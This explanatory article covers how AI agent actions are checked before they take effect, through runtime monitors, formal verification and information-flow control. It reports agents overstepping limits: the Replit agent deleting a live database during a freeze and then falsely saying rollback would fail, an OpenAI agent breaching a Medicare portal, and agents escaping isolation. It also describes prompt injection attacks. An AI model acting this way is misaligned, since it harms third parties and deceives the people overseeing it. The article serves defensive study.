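# Checking consequential AI actions before they take effect: verification, security review and ethical assessment

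## What does it mean to gate an AI action?

To gate an AI agent's action is to check it after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by acting through software tools or machines. Companies now use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, keep records and make bookings. Gating is much older than AI (operating systems have long checked whether a program may open a file), but agents give it new importance because nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do next and an agent can act faster than a person can watch.

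An agent acts by making tool calls, each of which is a single request to run a command, change a record, send a message or make a payment. The language model only produces text, some of which names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and carries out the request. A gate is a check outside the agent that an action must pass before it takes effect. It usually sits in or behind the software around the model, and it can allow the action, refuse it, change it or escalate it, usually to a person. The rules a gate applies are called its policy, and people may write them in ordinary or formal language. A program that checks each action against a policy just before execution is called a runtime monitor.

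### From proposal to effect

Suppose an electricity supplier runs an agent that handles overdue accounts, and the agent proposes to disconnect a household in arrears. The supplier's rule requires two notices, 28 days since the second notice, and no medical flag on the account (a yes-or-no field that marks homes where someone's health depends on the supply). According to the agent's data, the household meets every condition. But the record of the second notice comes from an email that the agent read, and a free-text note of a phone call mentions a home dialysis machine, although nobody set the flag.

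The disconnection begins as one step in a plan to confirm the notices, order the disconnection and write to the customer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), each paired with the state that holds just before it runs. The survey sorts checks by whether they run before, during or after execution. The timing determines what information is available to a check and what the check can still prevent.

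Checking the whole plan can reveal faults that no single step shows. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a rule that authentication must come before access to data, and they warn that steps that look plausible individually can do great damage together. In the invented case, this check could establish that the plan never consults the call notes. But agents revise their plans as results come back, so the actions they take may not be the ones that passed the check.

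A check before each step examines the actual tool call, including the account number, against current data. It is the last chance to find out whether the household has paid since the plan passed its check. But it covers only one step at a time, and an order to disconnect one account looks much like an order to disconnect any other.

Once the power is off, a check can only be an audit, which can establish what happened, help with repairs and perhaps prevent a repetition. An audit is more useful if someone has already prepared a way to undo the action. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a cleaning business whose agent updates job records. A consultant added a second agent that copies new records into a temporary buffer so that an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite. The electricity supplier can likewise restore the power, but it can't undo the patient's missed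 hours of dialysis.

### What makes an action consequential

Most tool calls need little checking. An action is consequential if getting it wrong would cause harm that is large, hard to undo, or borne by people who did not choose it. Uncertainty matters too, because the people in charge often do not know how large the harm would be or whether they could reverse it. These same properties help determine which checks an action should wait for. Two real cases show how an action can have some of these properties without the others.

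In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then produced a false statement that a rollback would not work, although Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes (The Stack, 2025). Replit later confirmed that the database had been restored from a backup (SFist, 2025), and a company spokesperson told IT Brew that the recovery relied on "checkpoints", which are saved earlier states of a project.

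The deletion was thus a serious harm that turned out to be reversible. Lemkin could not tell this at the time, because he was relying on the agent for the answer. A gate that treats reversible actions more leniently should check the systems concerned to establish whether an action is reversible (does a current backup exist?), and not rely on the agent's own output. Reversibility also depends on who controls what was changed. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a rollback product for agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's own systems are harder to undo.

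The second case took place in someone else's systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Without logging in, it managed to use the page where the public requests reports to get its own instructions executed on the server. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

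OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. It also said its models "took actions we did not intend", in a statement carried by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The known damage was small, but reading non-public files can't be undone, and the government agency and the public exposed to the risk had no part in setting the agent's task.

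The case also shows how slowly an audit can work. OpenAI's security team documented the access by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the event, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the event, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

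An agent can also harm third parties while doing an ordinary task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises Australia on cyber security, describes an agent that achieved its user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

### The requirements for a gate

In the 1970s, computer security researchers worked out what a gate needs. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach protected data. Anderson required that nothing can bypass the monitor, that the programs it controls cannot alter it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder also called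 for a check on every access and for mechanisms as simple as possible. They argued for refusal by default as well, so that a request goes through only if some rule permits it.

Agents make this harder. An agent with a general command line can often reach the same database by several routes, so a gate on only one route provides little assurance. An agent whose job is to edit files may be able to edit the file that holds the gate's settings. If the gate is itself a language model, it is far too large to verify in Anderson's sense.

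In the Replit case there seems to have been no gate. According to published accounts, the freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent could stop its commands from reaching the live database. As a remedy, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers use.

### Instructions and gates compared

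Software teams often place a file of written rules in a project for coding agents to read, and some rely on it as a control. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares such a file with a gate. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who registered the design in advance. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) each worked on small programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file, and with the vendors' own permission prompts switched off.

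All of the agents except Gemini CLI also met four temptations that Dhuri had built:

- a service that refused a request, beside an older route marked "do not use" that would have finished the job
- a destructive administrative command, beside a powerful access token that the task did not need
- a planted instruction to send the agent's own token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

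A gate protected everything except the package, using a filter with no AI model. The filter compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden requests, and blocked and logged any match.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Dhuri also ran the agents 45 times with no gate and a neutral file containing no checkable rule. In seven of those runs, a request of the same kind reached the service, which rejected three of them. In one gated run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route, and the gate denied them all. In its closing message, the agent then cited the file's requirement that a second operator confirm such a command.

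We don't know how far the rules file restrained the agents. Because of a scripting error, every run with the file at the guarded boundaries also had the gate in place, so the file was never tested there alone. It may have had some effect. In all five of its runs at the destructive command without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no found token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything, which seems right.

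The study gives clearer evidence of another weakness of instructions, which is that agents interpret them differently. One line of the file told agents to require an idempotency key (a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice) wherever a request might be repeated. Another told them to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI applied the line about keys to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's reading of the text was defensible, but argues that a real control should not depend on which agent reads it.

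The gate was also in place during the five runs in which OpenCode used the found token, but it let those requests through because its list of forbidden requests covered the destructive route and not the token. As Dhuri notes, a gate of this kind works only for boundaries that somebody can write down in advance.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Judging a gate requires both rates, since a gate that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

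The number of harmful actions also matters. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the gate has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It stops 18 harmful actions and lets two through, but it also blocks about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones. For a person reviewing the blocked actions, about eleven in twelve will be false alarms, which may be one reason people come to approve prompts with little scrutiny.

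Both rates presuppose that someone has already sorted actions into harmful and harmless, and the sorting depends on what the check is for.

### Rules, manipulation and rightness

The disconnection in the invented case satisfies the supplier's written rule, since the account shows two notices, that enough days have passed, and no flag. A gate that compares the account data with the rule will allow the order and, by that standard, will be correct. Runtime monitors can check whether an action satisfies the rules, and so can formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program, plan or action has a precisely stated property.

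Whether someone has manipulated the action is a separate question. The rule requires a second notice but does not specify how the supplier must know of it, and here the supplier is relying on an email. The email may be honest, but someone who wanted the household cut off could have written it, either as a false record or to plant instructions for the agent to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. To find out, a reviewer needs the email's provenance, a record of where it came from and what has influenced it. However, the published accounts of the Replit and Medicare cases mention no outside attacker, so a reviewer who looked only for one would probably have approved both actions.

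The remaining check, ethical review, is about whether the action is right, meaning whether the supplier could justify it to the people in the house. In the invented case, this depends on the call note. Even if the disconnection satisfied the rule and the email were genuine, the order might still cut the power to a dialysis machine. The rule refers only to the flag, so it does not settle whether anyone should read the call notes before a disconnection, or how much weight to give an unconfirmed remark in them.

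## What does formal verification of an action prove?

A formal proof can cover a single action or every action that a plan might lead to. It applies to a mathematical description of the action, the records the action relies on and the tools that carry it out. It can show that the electricity supplier's agent orders a disconnection only after two notices, a 28-day wait and a check of the medical flag. The proof assumes that the description matches the world, so it protects the household only as far as the description is accurate.

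### Writing the rule as a formula

A verifier needs a rule with exactly one meaning. The supplier's rule is partly a temporal rule, meaning that it constrains the order of events. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 rest on temporal logic of some kind. The ordering part of the supplier's rule fits on one line:

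¬disconnect W second_notice

The sign ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", means that the condition on its left holds until the event on its right occurs, or forever if that event never occurs. So disconnection cannot happen before the second notice.

This basic notation can't compare dates, or check that the notices went to the house that is about to lose its power. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore write their rules as formulas over a trace, which is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls with their inputs and results. In that style, and counting the account's earlier history as part of the trace, the supplier's rule becomes:

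∀d ∃n₁, n₂ : n₁ ≺ n₂ ≺ d ∧ house(n₁) = house(n₂) = house(d) ∧ day(d) − day(n₂) ≥ 28 ∧ flag(house(d)) = false

Here d is a disconnection, and n₁ and n₂ are notices. The formula requires that for every disconnection (∀d) there are two notices (∃n₁, n₂), one before the other and both before the disconnection (≺). In addition (∧), all three must concern the same house, the second notice must come at least 28 days before the disconnection, and the medical flag must be false.

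Suppose the account shows notices on 1 March and 3 April, and the agent proposes to disconnect on 6 May. The notices are in the right order and for the right house, 33 days have passed since the second, and nobody has set the flag. Every part of the formula is true, so the action passes, but no part of the formula refers to the call notes.

This check is a calculation about one action, and a runtime monitor can do it in a moment. A proof is useful when the supplier wants to know in advance that a plan will follow the rule for every household it might apply to.

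### From the formula to a proof

The method goes back to a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. He described each step of a program by a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which the step guarantees afterwards. Suppose the supplier's agent has this plan for household h:

1. Look up the account. This returns the number of notices k, the days t since the second notice, and the flag f. The postcondition is that all three match the account.
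2. If k ≥ 2, t ≥ 28 and f = false, order the disconnection. Otherwise stop.
3. Write to the customer.

The precondition of the disconnection tool is the supplier's rule. The verifier works through the plan and keeps track of everything that must be true at each point. When it reaches the disconnection, it has to show that those facts imply the precondition. He and colleagues write this requirement, called a verification condition, as Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. Σ(s) is everything known when the plan reaches state s, g is the test that led to this branch, and P is the tool's precondition. For the supplier's plan, it comes to:

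(k = notices(h) ∧ t = days(h) ∧ f = flag(h)) ∧ (k ≥ 2 ∧ t ≥ 28 ∧ f = false) ⇒ (notices(h) ≥ 2 ∧ days(h) ≥ 28 ∧ flag(h) = false)

A program called a solver tests this by searching for an exception, meaning values that make the left side true and the right side false. An account with fewer than two notices can't be an exception, because the left side requires k to equal the number of notices and to be at least two. The same reasoning rules out exceptions involving the days or the flag. Since no exception can exist, the condition holds for every household, including those with combinations of dates that no tester tried.

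If the plan never tests the flag, the left side no longer requires f to be false, and the solver finds a counterexample with two notices, 28 days and the flag set to true. An engineer, or the language model that wrote the plan, can use this counterexample to identify the missing test.

He and colleagues trace a failure of this kind in an airline agent. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only after a check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. The faulty plan looked up the reservation and its age, then cancelled. For the proof, their system, Soteria, adds a log to the plan for each relevant tool and an assertion at every point where the plan can end. Here, the assertion requires each entry in the cancellation log to have an earlier entry in the flight-check log for the same reservation, with the result "true". The plan never called the flight check, so that log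 was empty and the assertion failed. Dafny, the verifier Soteria uses, rejects such a plan before the agent makes any tool calls.

Proofs about whole plans can also cover duties that come later. For example, the supplier might require a letter after every disconnection. A monitor can't tell at the moment of disconnection whether the letter will follow, but a verifier can confirm that a letter follows any disconnection on every path through the plan. Soteria's tests include a similar rule that requires an agent to read a file back after writing it.

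### Proving the plan

Researchers applied such proofs to learning systems before language-model agents existed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues built a "shield" for systems that learn by trial and error. They used a temporal rule and a simplified model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could lead to an unavoidable violation of the rule. The shield either offered the learner only safe actions or replaced an unsafe choice, much as run-time assurance does in aircraft. The guarantee depended on the accuracy of the simplified model, as it does in the newer systems.

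Soteria combines a proof with a monitor. A language model builds a plan from a library of smaller, verified plans, and it gets up to eight retries if the proof fails. The agent then follows the plan while a monitor checks every tool call against the rules used in the proof. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward. Blocking alone can leave an agent with few tasks it can finish safely.

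He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and computer tasks with four language models. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while the best of four alternatives avoided violations on 93 percent of tasks. A violation here means breaking one of the formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works as designed should score 100 percent even if the formulas are poor.

With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56.0 percent with the best alternative, and 90.4 percent of the retail tasks, against 46.5 percent. On the computer tasks, Opus completed 18.6 percent with Soteria, but 30.2 percent with no guard if violations are ignored. So with this model, the paper's claim that safety and usefulness need not be traded off holds on two of its three benchmarks.

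He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. Adding the proof to an unverified plan raised the share of tasks without a violation from 74 to 80 percent with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 54 to 56 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Both reached 100 percent only when the monitor was added. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning attempts ended in a verified plan, so probably few of the remaining violations came from unverified plans. More likely, the agent departed from a correct plan. For workflows where such departures are unacceptable, Soteria has a strict mode that refuses any call outside the plan, even a harmless lookup.

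### Proving the policy

Another approach is to prove that the gate's own policy has no gaps, rather than verify the agent's plan. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network request, and records what the command does. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows everything it recorded.

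Whether Tether's policy allows an action depends on what has happened before. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copied file kept the inventory's "sensitive" label.

The proofs use mathematical induction to cover action sequences of any length. Tether ranks data as public, internal, sensitive or secret, and gives the agent's working memory the highest rank of anything the agent has read. One such proof shows that if this rank starts below "secret", it never reaches that level. Only reading data or receiving it from the network can raise the rank, and the policy blocks both when the source is secret. If the memory's rank is below "secret" before an action, it is therefore still below "secret" afterwards, because the higher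 of two ranks below "secret" is also below "secret". The same holds for each later action, so the rank stays below "secret" however many actions the agent takes.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. They used a language model to write proofs. A small trusted program inside the proof assistant Lean checks every step, which reduces the risk of relying on the model.

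Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, some of which included a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and raised a false alarm in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. The scope covered only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which left out background processes and database queries. They had also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so results might be worse on new tasks.

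In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) prove the narrower claim that a small program for allowing or refusing actions meets its preconditions and postconditions. A language model writes both the program and the conditions from a request in ordinary language. After a round of automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini attempts the proof. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again.

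On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9 percent to zero. But the proof does not seem to be the reason. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, attack success fell to zero before they reached the proof step. Attack success was also zero when an ordinary language model judged the same actions, although the agent then completed 40.2 percent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 percent under VeriGuard. The proof may still matter in cases that the benchmark does not contain.

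*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole set of rules before anyone deploys it. It describes each situation by a fixed list of facts with a limited number of possible values. The Z3 solver then searches for a combination of facts in which the rules permit something that a separate safety requirement forbids. Suppose the supplier adds a requirement that no disconnection may rest on an unconfirmed message from outside. Z3 would find almost exactly the invented case: two notices, enough days, no flag, and a second notice known only from an email. An engineer could then correct the rules. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov made planted instructions succeed less often on two benchmarks while largely preserving the agents' usefulness.

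### Checking actions and workflows

The review by Dantas and colleagues also covers three systems that apply formal rules at other points. AgentSpec is a runtime monitor whose rules consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. According to the review, it prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and reached full compliance in autonomous driving tests. But in experiments by He and colleagues, agents using AgentSpec followed the rules in 46.5 to 93.0 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. He and colleagues were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, so their results may understate how well it performs. Sistla and colleagues class AgentSpec with systems that evaluate each call in isolation, which would make rules about sequences hard to enforce and could also help explain the lower compliance.

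Agent-C acts earlier, while the language model is still writing a tool call. A solver excludes continuations that would break a temporal rule, so the model has to write a call that complies. The review reports that conformance with the rules rose with Agent-C from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task success also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. This is some evidence that an agent does better when it is given a permitted alternative than when it is simply refused.

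AgentProof checks workflows before deployment, using a diagram of steps and branches that developers have laid out. Of 18 workflows, 55 percent failed a policy on human approval and 27 percent had structural defects. The check takes less than a second for a diagram of up to 5,000 steps. It seems an easy way to discover that a workflow can bypass human approval, but it can't cover an agent that plans as it goes.

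Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence behind most of these results as very weak. They used GRADE, a scale from medical research, to judge nine main claims in the field. Seven received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the claims of 100 percent conformance and the AgentProof results. They were usually rated this low because they rested on one or two studies in a narrow domain, without independent replication. The other two claims were rated Moderate. The ratings are also fairly generous, because the reviewers started every claim at High, although GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

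One author did the review's original screening. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. Soteria, Tether and ActGov are not among the 38, and their results reported here come from their own developers. These limitations mean that nobody knows how well these systems would perform in an ordinary company, but they don't cast doubt on the proofs, which a computer can recheck.

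### Does the formula mean what people meant?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that software outside the model should enforce security rules. But it concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and calls this an open research problem.

The formula given earlier for the supplier's rule has this fault. It requires two notices before a disconnection but does not tie them to the current debt. A household that received two notices last year, paid in full and has just fallen behind again would satisfy the formula without receiving any new notice, so the solver would prove the plan correct for that household. Requiring both notices to concern the debt for which the supplier is cutting the power would fix the formula, but someone has to notice that this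 condition is missing.

Language models can now draft such formulas, and their drafts usually look right. Dantas and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid code 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark also tests planning problems rather than company policies. Its results show that valid code can have the wrong meaning, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens today.

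Newer results only partly fill the gap. In a study that the review describes, GPT-5 scored 96.3 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms when classifying whether plans conformed to a specification, but nobody verified that the formal models it generated along the way had the right meaning. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and people compared them with the written policy clause by clause. The process took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. While auditing their results, He and colleagues still had to correct formulas that encoded the policy wrongly and add others that were missing. They do not report how many, so the work gives no error rate for current models.

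A few hours is little time to spend on a policy that will govern thousands of actions. The clause-by-clause comparison also works well for the supplier's rule, because every clause concerns something countable. It would work much less well for a rule against "harmful" disconnections, because people disagree about which disconnections are harmful.

VeriGuard tries to catch misunderstandings by having a language model list ambiguities in the request and ask the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that whether the result is sound then depends on a person confirming that the constraints match the intention. Such a question might well have exposed the problem with last year's notices, but the user could also have answered it hastily.

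### Are the facts true?

The supplier's proof assumed that the values returned by the account lookup match the account, whether or not the account is correct. The proof would still hold if someone had invented the second notice in an email and the agent had copied it into the record.

Soteria can narrow this gap because its rules can specify where a value must come from. One of its airline rules requires the refund amount to derive from a reservation lookup, so the agent can't make it up. The supplier could similarly require notice dates to come from its own mailing system. That rule would stop the disconnection in the invented case, at least until someone confirmed the second notice. It would not help if the mailing system contained an error.

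The program that VeriGuard verifies needs definite inputs, such as a user's role or an email's recipients, but the information about an agent's action often arrives as free text. A second component, a language model, reads the text and fills in the values. The proof guarantees that the program reaches the right decision for the values it receives, but not that those values are correct. Zhang and colleagues criticise VeriGuard for verifying a policy's logic separately from the situations an agent meets. ActGov uses the same fixed list of facts in the proof and at runtime, but a language model still supplies some of them, including whether a value came from an untrusted source. Limiting the model to a few permitted answers makes its errors easier to contain, although an attacker who can influence the answer can still influence the decision.

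The supplier's case shows why designers accept this risk. The fact that matters most to the household is the dialysis machine, which a gate that reads only database fields will miss. Using a language model to fill in a field called "possible medical need" might capture it from the call notes, but then one of the inputs to the proof is uncertain.

### Does the model include the effects that matter?

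Soteria's proofs also assume that each tool behaves as described. Its monitor tests part of this assumption by comparing the result of every call with the tool's postcondition, and stops the agent if they don't match. This check would catch a disconnection tool that reported success for the wrong address, but not an effect missing from the tool's description.

Experience with conventional software suggests that failures in verified systems tend to come from such assumptions. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with formal proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where the verified parts met unverified ones.

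Tether shows the same pattern. Its proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and a separate component has to determine which of these a real command performs. Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks, and 40 percent of attacks on the first version succeeded. The faults were in the component that observes commands. For example, it did not account for hard links, which can give one file two names. After three rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

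Other effects cannot be represented in any such model. An agent with permission to edit a program may add a malicious line to it, and at the level of files and network connections this looks like any other edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other are beyond any formal monitor because someone or something has to interpret the content. The disconnection is also such a case, because its postcondition is that the supply to an address is off, and the model does not represent anyone for whom that could be dangerous.

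### The Guaranteed Safe AI debate

Some researchers want models that do include the people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a general plan for AI systems with proofs of safety. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of a certain harm is below some limit. Soteria has the same structure on a small scale, with descriptions of a few tools instead of a model of the world.

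Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof is always about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no stronger than the match between the symbols and the world. For software, the match is close, because engineers build computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions. Dickson thinks the match is far too loose for the dangers that most concern the proposal's supporters. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond present biology and measurements of the starting conditions more detailed than anyone can collect. He doubts that AI will supply such models before the dangers arrive.

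Defenders of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, have replied that it never called for certainty or a complete simulation of the world. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with simplified models and add safety margins for what they don't know. A world model can be similarly cautious by treating an effect as possible unless there is good reason to exclude it. The first applications could be narrow ones where people understand the physics well, and AI systems could help write the models for people to check.

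Both sides agree that the guarantee is relative to a model, so they disagree mainly about how good models can become, and how soon. For agents that act through software, the answer depends heavily on where the harm would occur. A ban on destructive commands during a freeze, as in the Replit case, concerns events inside a computer, many of which a system like Tether can describe well. Dickson's objection is much stronger when the harm occurs in somebody's home.

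The supplier could still follow the defenders' advice to be cautious by treating every household as possibly dependent on its power until someone has read the account's notes. This would add only one condition to the formula, and a solver could prove that no plan gets around it. But the gate would then block every disconnection until a reader had gone through the notes, and the proof could not show that the reader understood them.

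## What does a security review of an action establish?

A formal proof assumes the agent's data is correct, so its result is the same whether the second notice is real or forged. A security reviewer asks who could have influenced the action and what the action could affect. In the supplier's case, whoever wrote the email about the second notice might have influenced the action. What the action could affect depends on the agent's login, which may allow the agent to disconnect only one household or every household in the region.

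### Threat models

Reviewers can answer these questions only relative to a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they can control and which parts of the system are trustworthy. The main threats to agents are:

- planted instructions (prompt injection) in an email, web page or file that the agent reads
- stolen or excessive permissions, which let an attacker act as the agent or do more damage by steering it
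- tampered tools and data, such as an altered tool description or a false entry in a record

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed between trusted and untrusted parts of the system in a way a sound policy would have forbidden. In at least six, the agent also had more access than it needed. One attack used instructions hidden in a code file to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read secret keys and leak them through a network diagnostic command. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly allowed this one without approval.

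The leaking command was therefore within the rules, although an attacker had chosen what it carried. An attacker can often get what they want through an action the rules permit. Someone who wants a household cut off needs only a false record that makes the supplier's ordinary rule apply. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds that data can end up in the wrong place even when every tool call matches what the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to debug a program and email a report to a colleague might include a password it found while debugging.

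Most of the designs described below assume that the user, the tools and the model that plans the work can be trusted, and treat only outside data as suspect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the model as untrusted, so that protection doesn't depend on whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own objectives. It mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the Replit and Medicare cases, this incident involved no known outside attacker.

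### Inspecting the action itself

The simplest check examines the action, as the agent wrote it, and the system it will run on. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such checks on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and 640 edits to program files.

For each command, a small program with no AI model checked whether the syntax was valid, whether the named tool existed on the machine, and whether the tool's documentation listed the options used. Together, these checks caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and raised a false alarm on 10.0 percent of valid ones. The checks on syntax and tool names caught half of all errors. All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, which sometimes failed to find a genuine option in the documentation.

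These percentages depend on how Althoubi built the test. The invalid commands came in four equal groups: bad syntax, missing tools, invalid long options and invalid short options. Checking syntax and tool names catches all of the first two groups, so it was bound to score 50 percent. The share would be much lower if real agents mostly got the options wrong. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, which is too few to show what mistakes real agents usually make.

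The results on edits are more worrying. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit arrives. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of files after a one-line shift, without an error message. Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong function 12.7 percent of the time even when nothing had moved, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

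Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, as long as the software rejected edits that matched more than one passage. They succeeded only 17.6 percent of the time once the file had changed, but the failures produced an error the agent could respond to. Althoubi also built a guard that tolerates small differences and rejects doubtful matches. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51 percent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 percent for a more permissive method.

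The supplier could use the same idea. An order to disconnect "row 40 of today's list" will cut off the wrong customer if someone adds a row above it. An order that includes the account number, name and address can fail without disconnecting anyone if those details don't match.

Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes and that its environment contains no adversary. Any valid command would pass these checks, even if its effect is harmful, and an attacker's commands are usually valid. A pass shows only that the system can carry out the action as written.

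### Tracking who influenced an action

A gate can find out who influenced an action only by following data from its source. This method is called information-flow control, and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave it a mathematical form in 1976. Each piece of data carries labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an integrity label, which records what sources influenced the data, and a confidentiality label, which records who may observe it.

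Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. In its simplest form, an integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Data that comes from several sources gets the least trusted of their labels:

T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

The sign ⊔ stands for combining two labels. If the agent writes a sentence based on the account record (T) and an email (U), the sentence is untrusted. The gate can then allow a consequential tool call only when

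ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ₀ is the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the values passed to it. The call is blocked if the decision or any of the values is untrusted.

Policies can be less strict than this. For a tool that sends messages, FIDES can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted message body. A web page can then supply the content of a summary but cannot determine who receives it.

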